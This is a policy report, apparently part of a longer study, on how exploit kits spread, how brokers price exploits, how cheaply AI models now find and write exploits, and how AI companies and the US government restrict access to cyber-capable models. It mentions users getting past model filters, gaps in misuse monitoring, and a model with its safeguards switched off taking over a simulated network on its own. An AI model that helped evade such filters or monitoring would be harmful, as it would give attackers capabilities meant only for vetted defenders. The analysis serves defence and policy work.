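Williams chose his buyer, but nobody has publicly explained how Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, passed from one user to the next. In *Coruna* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group identified three users in a single year. In February 2025 it captured part of the kit being used by a customer of a surveillance company it did not name. That summer it found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected iPhone users in a particular area. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put the kit on many fake finance and cryptocurrency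 sites, which attacked visitors with vulnerable iPhones in any location and searched their phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details.

Coruna contained 23 exploits in five chains. Each exploit in a chain gets past another layer of the phone's defences until the attacker controls the phone. Together, the chains covered versions of Apple's iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. Apple had patched the browser flaw exploited by the February sample 13 months before Google captured the sample, and the kit does not work on the latest iOS. Its later users were therefore attacking people who had not updated their phones.

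The exploits' age suggests one reason a kit like this might change hands. After a patch, an exploit is worth much less to a spy whose target updates promptly, but a thief can still use it on millions of old phones. Google suspects a market in "second hand" exploits, though it says the actual route is unclear. The kit could also have been stolen, or captured by a target, which is the explanation Symantec favours for how the Buckeye group got NSA tools. Capture seems less likely here because the criminals had a debugging version of the kit with internal code names, which an earlier user would have had no reason to send to a target.

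There is less evidence about who wrote Coruna. Google found that the code contains detailed comments in native English, and that two of its exploits use flaws that also appeared in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone hacking campaign that the security firm Kaspersky discovered in 2023. Google did not say who built the kit. The Hacker News (2026) reports that iVerify, a mobile security company, sees similarities to tools developed by groups affiliated with the U.S. government. Similar code can come from a common author, but it can also be copied, and different people can write exploits for the same flaw.

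iVerify called the criminal campaign the first mass attack on iPhones that anyone had observed. Fifteen days after describing Coruna, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on DarkSword, another iPhone exploit chain that several groups had adopted.

### How fast others used Hacking Team's exploits

Coruna spread over months, but a public leak spreads much faster. In July 2015 a hacker broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and published about 400 gigabytes of its files. The files included an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Flash Player, which many web browsers then used to play video.

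The files became public on Sunday, 5 July, and word of the flaw was circulating by Monday afternoon, according to Vulners. Hacking Team's demonstration only opened the computer's calculator, but it came with long instructions. Before Adobe released the patch it had planned for Wednesday, criminals had added an exploit for the flaw to three exploit kits, which are packages that attack people when they visit a web page. One kit was installing ransomware, SecurityWeek reported. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015), published by the security firm F-Secure, reports that six kits had the exploit by 13 July.

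Espionage groups also used the leak. In *The Italian Connection*, Shadowserver traced two Flash exploits from the files and found that an unknown party had built at least two toolkits around them and shared the toolkits with several such groups believed to be in China.

Microsoft's patch had been out for two months when WannaCry spread, but attacks using Hacking Team's files began within days of the leak, before any patch existed. This supports Schneier's view that the NSA's warning to Microsoft prevented a worse disaster. The Flash exploit among those files did less damage than it might have, because it required somebody to open a web page and could not spread between machines by itself.

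The security firm Malwarebytes, quoted by Security Affairs, thought Hacking Team's detailed instructions might explain the speed. A company that must share a flaw with outsiders can therefore reduce the danger by sharing less about how to exploit it, as Microsoft later did.

### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given selected security firms early details of flaws in Microsoft's products. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically hear about a flaw two weeks before the patch, according to Briefly's *Microsoft cuts off China's early access to bug disclosures*. They use the time to update their products to detect attacks on the flaw, so customers have some protection when the patch is released and attackers begin to study it.

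Information from the programme has leaked before. In 2012 Microsoft blamed a Chinese company for passing on confidential information about a critical Windows flaw. In 2021 the programme was again suspected of leaking after attacks on Exchange, Microsoft's email server. The security company TecnetOne describes both cases but cites no finding that confirmed or ruled out a leak in the second.

The largest case concerned SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in Berlin and reported the flaw to Microsoft. MAPP members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro (quoted in Outlook Business, *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*). Attackers began probing SharePoint servers on 7 July,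 hours after the last notice, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. On 22 July Microsoft (2025) named two Chinese state groups among the attackers, and a third China-based group that was installing ransomware. The attacks reached as many as 400 organisations, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems*.

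Childs thought someone in the programme had most likely used the notices to build the exploits. The timing fits, but the gap of a few hours is weaker evidence than it seems because members had received the first notice 13 days earlier. Someone could also have found the flaw independently, particularly after the contest had shown that SharePoint had a serious weakness. Microsoft investigated but published no findings and accused no firm. A leak also would not account for all the damage, because Microsoft had to issue further updates for flaws closely related to those it had already disclosed.

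In July 2025, Microsoft began limiting what it shares with members of its early-warning program in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). Those members now get a general written description of a flaw instead of proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack works (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025). The title of FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) overstates the change, because the firms still learn that a flaw exists.

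Microsoft judges members by the laws they must obey. Unlike looking for a culprit, this does not require proof that anyone leaked. It also covers honest firms, because a contract with Microsoft cannot release a company from a legal duty to its government. But this test would not have caught Williams, an Australian working for an American company.

The new limit may also protect less than it did in 2025, when turning a written description into an exploit took an expert substantial work. Mythos Preview has written exploits from published fixes. A description reveals less than a fix, but an attacker with a strong model needs less information than before.

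### Choosing partners and cutting them off

Without early-warning partners, Microsoft would have no partner leaks, but every security firm would start work on the day of the patch, at the same time as the attackers. Excluding only Chinese firms would cause a similar problem on a smaller scale, because their customers also run Microsoft's products. Mei Danowski, who writes about China's security industry, told The Wire China (2025) that two Chinese firms, VenusTech and NSFOCUS, were reasonable choices, with long histories and large international businesses. Other experts said that Chinese security companies are more willing than others to take part in offensive hacking, and the article's example is Qi An Xin, another MAPP member.

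The risk grows with the number of partners, but it depends even more on who they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 partners each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

Halving the list to 25 partners lowers the chance of a leak from 39 to 22 per cent. Adding just two partners with a 30 per cent chance each, perhaps because the law obliges them to share what they learn, raises it from 39 to 70 per cent. Dropping those two would therefore reduce the risk more than dropping 25 of the others, and would leave far more users protected. But risky recipients can be hard to identify in advance, and nobody would have listed Trenchant's future general manager as one.

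| Case | Who let the capability out | Apparent motive | Time to notice | What could be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trenchant | A manager with full access | Money | About 30 months | Nothing already sold |
| Coruna | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps resale | Unknown | Nothing, but patches protect updated phones |
| Hacking Team | An outside hacker | Probably to expose the company | At once, on publication | Nothing, and no patch existed at first |
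| SharePoint, 2025 | Possibly a MAPP member | Unknown | About two weeks after the first probing | Exploit code in future notices |

Microsoft was the only holder that could withdraw anything, because its partners depended on a continuing supply of new information. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can likewise cut a partner off, but it cannot recall the flaws and exploits the partner has already obtained from the model. A dishonest employee at the partner could copy them to a portable drive, as Williams did.

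The developer also keeps its own record of what each partner asked the model to do. A manager at the partner firm could not alter that record or take charge of an inquiry that relied on it. But the record identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it. This weakness mattered in 2026, when outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. The record also doesn't show what happens to an exploit afterwards, because an engineer who plans to fix a flaw can make the same request as one who plans to sell it.

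## How exploit brokers set prices, and what AI does to the cost

Peter Williams could find a buyer easily because the exploit trade already had brokers, standard contracts and advertised prices. People in this trade have had to price the risk that someone else will find a flaw and the risk that it will leak, the same two risks an agency faces when it keeps a flaw secret. Their prices are also one of the few guides to what a model that writes exploits might be worth to someone who buys or steals access to it.

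### How a sale works

A seller first describes which product and versions the exploit attacks, how often it works, and whether the victim has to do anything, without revealing the flaw itself. Neither side can trust the other at this stage, because a buyer who sees the exploit first could keep it without paying, and a seller who is paid first could deliver code that fails or sell the same flaw to someone else.

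Brokers earn a commission for managing this problem. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) describes the terms set by Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon. Shwartz charged companies 17 per cent and governments 15 per cent, and paid sellers nothing in advance. After about 14 days of testing, if the exploit worked, the seller received part of the price, then the rest over three to six months.

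The contracts in Hacking Team's leaked files show the same pattern. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists a Flash exploit that Hacking Team bought in 2013 for $45,000. The company paid half at first and a quarter in each of the next two months. Payments under such contracts stop if the software's maker patches the flaw, so the seller bears part of the risk of a patch.

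At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, the Flash seller could expect to lose only about $160 of the $45,000. Even at 50 per cent a year, the expected loss is about $1,900, because the instalments run for just two months. Instalments do more to protect the buyer when other people are already close to finding the flaw, or when the seller leaks it or sells it widely. The buyer bears the risk after the last instalment and has to allow for it in the price.

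Sellers charge more for exclusive ownership of an exploit. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked about $30,000 for an exploit against Fortinet's remote-access software, or $60,000 to sell it to only one buyer. Each additional owner may leak the exploit or use it carelessly, which is probably one reason bought exploits had such short lives in RAND's records.

Exploits also need maintenance, because any update to the target may break them, even if the target's maker has not noticed the flaw. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million phone exploit that costs $200,000 a month to maintain. Williams sold Operation Zero similar support on a smaller scale.

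The final customer is usually a government, which may buy the exploit itself or a finished spying service. The Israeli company NSO Group sold the service, and its 2016 list prices were $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for spying on ten iPhones, or $115,000 a phone including installation. A hundred more targets cost another $800,000, or $8,000 each. NSO could charge so little for the extra targets because it reused the same exploits, though each use gave another target a chance to capture them.

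### What buyers advertise

Most brokers keep their prices private. Zerodium, an American broker, began publishing a list in November 2015, and later rivals did the same. The table gives the highest advertised price for a set of exploits that takes over a phone remotely, with Apple's reward for comparison.

| Date | Buyer | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
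| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | not listed |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense (Dubai) | $3 million | $3 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero (Russia) | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |
| August 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 2025 | Apple (reward for reporting) | $2 million | – |

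The price of an iPhone exploit rose fourteenfold from Zerodium's first list to Crowdfense's 2024 list, or by roughly a third each year. Better defences probably explain part of the rise. A change in the product may also have contributed, because by 2019 Zerodium's top price was for a zero-click attack, which works without the owner tapping on anything. Buyers offer much more for such attacks. In March 2025, Operation Zero offered $1.5 million for a zero-click attack on the messaging service Telegram and $500,000 for one that needed a single click.

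The $20 million offer looks more like publicity than a price. Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, cut the offer to $2.5 million two years later. That same month, a new start-up was offering $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone, according to a TechCrunch headline cited in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*.

The gap between Apple's reward and Crowdfense's prices may be narrower than it looks. According to the compilation, 2022 research by Dellago, Simpson and Woods found that sales usually closed at 30 to 70 per cent of the advertised maximum. At those rates, Crowdfense's advertised $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit would come to between $1.5 million and $4.9 million, a range that includes Apple's $2 million. Apple's figure is also a maximum, but a researcher who reports to Apple can talk about the work afterwards, does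 not have to maintain the exploit and knows who the customer is.

### The few sales on record

Brokers use price lists as advertisements. They can offer a high price for an exploit that hardly anyone can supply, with little risk of having to pay it, and the offer attracts sellers of lesser exploits. Actual sales become public mainly through leaks, court cases and the occasional seller who talks, so the record over-represents people who were careless or got caught. AI research agents did much of the work on the compilation, and it contains mistakes, such as the wrong date for Williams's sentencing. Its individual figures are less trustworthy than the overall pattern.

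In 2007, the American researcher Charlie Miller described how widely offers for a single flaw could vary. One US agency offered $80,000 for his Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version of the system, then paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000. Miller couldn't tell which of these was the market price, and there may not have been one.

Buyers also sometimes pay more than brokers advertise. In March 2016 the FBI paid Azimuth Security, which later became part of Trenchant, $900,000 for the tool that unlocked the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone. Zerodium was then advertising $500,000 for a more powerful attack that worked remotely. But the FBI urgently needed the tool for its own use, whereas Zerodium was a broker that still had to find a customer.

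The compilation compares Operation Zero's $20 million offer with the average of about $162,000 that the broker paid Williams for each of eight tools, and calls the gap the most important fact about modern prices. The comparison is poor because the offer was for complete control of a phone, nobody has said publicly what Williams's tools attacked, and his contracts were for about three times what he received.

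Leaked documents show that the NSA set aside $25.1 million in 2013 for secretly buying vulnerabilities. In 2011, the American company Endgame sold a package of 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million. At that price, the NSA's budget would have covered about 250 flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Healey's estimate that the government added only single digits to its stock each year. The NSA may have paid far more for each flaw, or many may have come with non-disclosure agreements, which would have kept them away from the review board and out of any estimate based on it.

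### American and Chinese suppliers

The two largest powers in this field get their exploits differently, and only the American method produces anything like a market price. Ellis draws here on *Crash, Exploit, and Burn*, a 2025 report by DeSombre Bernsen for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

American agencies depend on a small number of trusted firms. Mark Dowd of Azimuth told an interviewer that for most of its existence the company took new customers only if existing ones recommended them. Even an agency from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, first had to convince Azimuth that it would handle the exploits safely. Sellers also worry about leaks, and some deal with the risk by turning customers away rather than charging them more.

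China has built a system that moves people and software flaws from hacking contests to its security services. After the government stopped Chinese researchers from entering a leading foreign contest, they competed at the Tianfu Cup in China. In 2018 the contest paid $200,000 for an iPhone exploit that was later used against Uyghurs. Its prize money peaked at $1.88 million in 2021 and had fallen to about $140,000 by 2023. The government has less need to bid for flaws because it can require companies to report them within 48 hours.

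Many Chinese customers buy stolen information and let the contractor decide how to get it. Leaked files and American court papers show that the contractor i-Soon worked with 43 provincial and municipal security bureaus and charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Access to Vietnam's economy ministry cost about $55,000.

DeSombre Bernsen also found that Chinese agencies seldom retire an exploit after somebody detects it. The best teams use it first and then pass it down to weaker ones, so the agencies keep getting value from it after the flaw is public. An American agency that drops an exploit once it becomes public gets no further value from it. If AI shortens the time that exploits stay secret, American agencies that do this will probably lose more than Chinese ones.

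### What AI work costs

Anthropic published costs for several of Mythos Preview's early projects. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, or up to $20 a run. The runs produced several dozen findings, at a few hundred dollars each. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

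A thousand runs on OpenBSD did not produce a way to take over a machine. The most serious flaw they found, the 27-year-old one, only crashes the target. At the same price per run, the several thousand Linux scans would have cost perhaps $60,000 to $100,000, and they produced no working remote exploit.

The cost of finding flaws has since fallen fast. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a test in which seven publicly available models looked for one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best early model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and by September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in the result. More importantly, its researchers knew the flaw was there, whereas an attacker would not know and would also have to pay to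 search code that contains nothing useful.

AI models still often fail on hard targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, while its predecessor solved 34. If every attempt cost the same, each success would cost 2.6 times as much as a single attempt once failed attempts are included.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview completed in April, and with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous OpenAI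 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

The test conditions helped the model. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the result seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

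Every run succeeded, so the $168 needs no correction for failed attempts. It is about 1/330 of i-Soon's $55,000 for the Vietnamese ministry, but i-Soon had to break into a real network, avoid its defenders, deliver what it found and make a profit. The $168 paid for computing. An attacker would also need a way to use the model without its safeguards, because the version OpenAI sells to ordinary customers has them on, unlike the one the institute tested.

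### One exploit, costed in full

It is fairer to compare exploits of the same kind. In 2014 Hacking Team paid $95,000 for exclusive rights to a Windows exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. The seller had asked for $150,000. Mythos Preview wrote two exploits of this type for Linux. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day.

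On those figures, AI has cut the price by 98 or 99 per cent. But the model started from flaws that were already public. Both exploits also need a setting that most well-protected machines disable, and the researchers expect that just rebuilding Linux with different options would break them. A customer like Hacking Team would have wanted an unknown flaw and an exploit that works on every target. The table adds the cost of that missing work. The first two lines are based on Anthropic's figures, and the other two are guesses at what experts would charge.

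| Work | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for an unknown flaw | $20,000 | The thousand OpenBSD runs |
| Writing the exploit, including failures | $4,000 | $2,000 an attempt, half of which succeed |
| Expert checking | $5,000 | Assumed: one week |
| Making it reliable on the target's versions | $40,000 | Assumed: two months |
| **Total** | **$69,000** | |

The total is at least 35 times the advertised cost of writing the exploit, and not far below what Hacking Team paid. It may be too low, because the OpenBSD search found nothing that could take over a machine. Human work makes up about two thirds of the total, so a 90% cut in the model's charges would lower it by less than a third.

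The human share will shrink, though. Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports by hand and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, said that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Once a model can also test an exploit on every version of a target and repair it after each update, the largest item in the table will shrink too.

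### Cheaper exploits or dearer ones

People in the exploit trade disagree about how AI will affect prices. Some predict that it will increase the supply of exploits until prices fall. Others expect software makers to use AI to find and patch flaws sooner, so that most exploits stop working quickly and the few that last become more valuable.

The predictions conflict less than they seem to, because exploits could get much cheaper while continuous access became more expensive. A buyer who wants continuous access cares about the cost per year, which is *P*/*L* for an exploit that costs *P* and lasts *L* years on average. At RAND's average life of 6.9 years, a $5 million phone exploit costs about $720,000 a year. If half of all such flaws became public each year, the average life would be about 17 months, and the same exploit would cost about $3.5 million a year. Its price would have to fall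 to about $1 million to bring the yearly cost back to $720,000.

An exploit with a shorter useful life is worth less, all else being equal. IT Brief New Zealand similarly argues that a secret flaw loses value as independent discovery becomes more likely. The best exploits can rise in price only if they become scarce faster than they lose useful life, or if buyers expect them to outlast the rest.

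AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* takes the second view. The company, which had reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings with smaller models, argues that a flaw any model finds on the first try has no value to a buyer, because buyers pay for exclusivity. That seems right. AISLE also cites the rise in broker prices as proof that hard-to-find flaws are gaining value. But most of that rise came between 2015 and 2024, before any model could do this work, so it shows only that phones became harder to hack.

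There is some evidence from 2026 about the supply of exploits, but almost none about their prices. In October, The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reported that the security company XBOW had combined three flaws into an attack that runs code on a Windows computer through the Chrome browser. The work took six days with a publicly available model. The headline's $250,000 is a twelfth of Crowdfense's top offer for a Chrome zero-day in 2024. The same month, The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) reported that an unreleased Anthropic model had built five working attacks on major platforms in laboratory tests.

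Both cases suggest that AI can now add to the supply of exploits near the top of the price range. Neither added to what brokers can sell, because the makers have patched the flaws. XBOW's attack was also the work of specialists, and Ellis expects experts with AI to keep outperforming AI alone on the hardest targets, citing a 2025 US government contest in which the three best AI systems all came from elite security teams. That expectation, published in April, is less certain now that a model has built five such attacks in a laboratory.

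Apple spent five years building a protection against memory errors into its newest phones, and Google has cut the number of such flaws found in Android from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024. Brokers pay the most for exploits against these products. Yet Ellis notes that in 2025, for the first time, commercial spyware companies exploited more zero-days than government groups did. This suggests that phone exploits had not become too expensive to be worth buying, since otherwise those companies should have been leaving the business.

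The compilation contains no published price for an exploit sold since Mythos Preview appeared. The Russian news article *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, 2026) describes an iPhone flaw that its finders allegedly kept from Apple so that they could rent it out. This hints at a change in contracts, though one disputed case doesn't establish a trend. Renting suits a market in which exploits soon stop working, because the customer can stop paying when that happens.

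Prices will most likely diverge. Flaws that public models find easily should become nearly worthless to a government buyer, while flaws that the best models miss should hold or gain value. Brokers' price lists would be slow to show this, because brokers advertise only the top of the market and can leave an old price up for years.

### What stolen access might fetch

Exploit prices give a rough estimate of what access to a restricted model is worth. A thief who used the model to produce two exploits a month, at the cost of $69,000 each worked out above, and sold them for $200,000 each would make a profit of $262,000 a month. If public models caught up after six months, the thief would have earned about $1.6 million, less than Crowdfense offers for one good iPhone exploit. A thief whose model could produce even one of those would earn several times as much. The value of access therefore depends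 mainly on whether the model can do what public models cannot, and for how long.

A government would value a stolen model differently, because it wants the access and doesn't need to resell anything. If the model replaced half of a vulnerability-purchasing budget the size of the NSA's in 2013, the government would save about $12.5 million a year, but the intelligence could be worth far more.

The terms of exploit contracts suggest how a sale of stolen access to a restricted AI model would go. The developer can cut off a stolen account, so the seller of a login could not promise that it would work next week, and a sensible buyer would pay in small instalments. Stolen model weights would keep working after the developer discovered the theft. But the seller could copy them, and a buyer could not confirm that nobody else had a copy, which should lower the price as it does for a non-exclusive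 exploit. Weights may also end up in what ForkLog's *The zero-day market* describes as a second market for leaked hacking tools, separate from the brokers.

These sums indicate how hard a thief might try, but they are a bad guide to how much a developer should spend on stopping one. Buyers pay for what an exploit can do for them, so the price doesn't reflect the victims' losses. According to a chart in Forbes, a Windows exploit sold for about $60,000 to $120,000 in 2012, when the NSA probably already had EternalBlue. The common estimate of the damage from NotPetya, which used EternalBlue, is $10 billion.

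## Who gets access to restricted cyber models, and who decides

Anthropic and OpenAI picked the first users of their restricted cyber models themselves. The US government has had a say since June 2026, and for two weeks that month a government order kept everyone from using Anthropic's two strongest models. Congress has passed no law on who should get such a model, so the companies and the government have been working out the rules as they go.

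### What differential access means

Differential access means shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The term comes from *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS criticized developers for usually asking how criminals might misuse a capability but seldom asking whether defenders could benefit from it. If a developer denies everyone access, a foreign intelligence service can still steal a model or build its own, while a hospital it attacks has nothing comparable. IAPS calls this danger an "offensive overhang".

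The paper sets out three approaches, each stricter than the last. Promote Access is for low-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model openly and may also encourage defenders to adopt it through early access or subsidies. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its customers are, monitors them, and gives trusted users more access than the public. Deny by Default is for models that would give an ordinary criminal gang the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders get access, perhaps under supervision, and in the extreme case access is limited to the developer and governments.

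A developer chooses among these approaches by considering the model, the possible users and its own goals. IAPS recommends rating the model on the UK AI Security Institute's scale, which runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (an expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The model's rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is rated 5. For each possible user, the developer considers how securely they could handle the model and how many people depend on them. A developer that wants to clean up open-source code would pick different users from one that is worried about power cuts.

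These considerations can conflict. A small water company is critical to its customers, but it may have no security staff, and an attacker could easily steal its login. IAPS therefore favours organisations whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers and security firms, although the water company still depends on what those suppliers choose to fix.

The scale compares a model with human hackers, but the case for restricting a model depends on what attackers can already get. A model rated 5 keeps that rating when an equally skilled free model appears, even though restricting it then protects hardly anyone. The paper suggests widening access once open models have caught up and recommends that developers keep reassessing, but it sets no dates for reassessment.

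One of the 2025 paper's examples is a small "rapid response force" of companies at the centre of the software industry, who would use a new model to repair their own products. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that three of the possible members they named in the 2025 paper, Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, later joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The 2025 paper classed this example as Manage Access, but Glasswing, with only about 50 organisations, began closer to Deny by Default.

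### Anthropic's move from invitations to applications

Glasswing started in April 2026 with twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organisations all had code that many others rely on. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before receiving access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

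Anthropic could not keep expanding access by invitation because it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the strongest cyber tools.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, but with more safeguards. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic's service passes Fable 5 users' questions on certain cybersecurity or biology topics to an older model, Opus 4.8. The restriction therefore depends on filters, and a member of the public who gets past them could use some of the capabilities available to vetted users.

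Later public models work similarly. Their safeguards "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which announced new terms on 6 October. Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. The tier determines how much the filters let through. The table is based on the current terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

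| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
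| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but now longer because of demand | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. An applicant that runs a power grid, for example, must still show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic's tiers depend more on the work than on the organisation's importance, whereas IAPS's sample tiers had given the fullest access to the makers of the most widely used software. Anthropic's approach is a sensible way to screen applicants, because a software maker that only wants to check flaws in its own code does not need to rehearse an attack on a bank.

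An individual applicant must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its address and registration number, describes its security work and confirms that it protects its accounts. For Red Team Access it must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. A testing firm needs outside evidence of its competence, such as recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without such credentials can offer a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent client reference or report.

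These checks establish that applicants are who they claim to be and have a legitimate reason to use the model. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold exploits to a Russian broker, would probably have passed them, because his job gave him such a reason.

Monitoring is the better safeguard against someone like Williams, and Anthropic normally requires enrolled users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. But organisations exempt from data retention can still use the program internally. Some may need the exemption because their data is secret, and Anthropic may then have no record of their requests.

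### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, two months before Glasswing. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised model. In August, OpenAI divided the program, now called Daybreak, into two levels for verified users. It recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders for work such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity and allows authorised offensive testing.

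The two access levels differed widely at launch. In tests described in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 per cent of requests for advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent with its normal safeguards and 2 per cent in the version for Blue users. OpenAI had removed the outer filters for Blue users, so the remaining refusals probably came from the model's training. Blue users may still have gained a good deal on milder requests, which the tests did not cover.

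The current terms, from a help page by OpenAI, give Blue users even less with the newest models.

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
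| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The exception covers Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model in the last row and described it as trained to stay within the limits researchers set.

GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, took over the British institute's simulated network in every run. Blue users get the same version as everybody else, with standard safeguards. That version is still useful for defence, because OpenAI says the standard safeguards allow uses such as threat modelling, secure code review and patching.

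In June, Ee and Kraprayoon contrasted Anthropic, which favoured limiting access to a small group, with OpenAI, which argued for wider distribution with graduated safeguards. By December this difference had largely disappeared. An independent bug hunter can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which includes a Mythos model, and expect an answer in about two days. OpenAI generally requires Red approval for fewer refusals on its strongest general models. Nobody has published a test of what the two companies' filters let through at each level, so it is hard to tell which company now gives an ordinary defender more access.

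### The executive order of 2 June 2026

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, called the order a marked change from his largely hands-off approach to AI. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to jointly design a framework that developers could join voluntarily.

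*White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains the steps. A developer submits a model for evaluation, and the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

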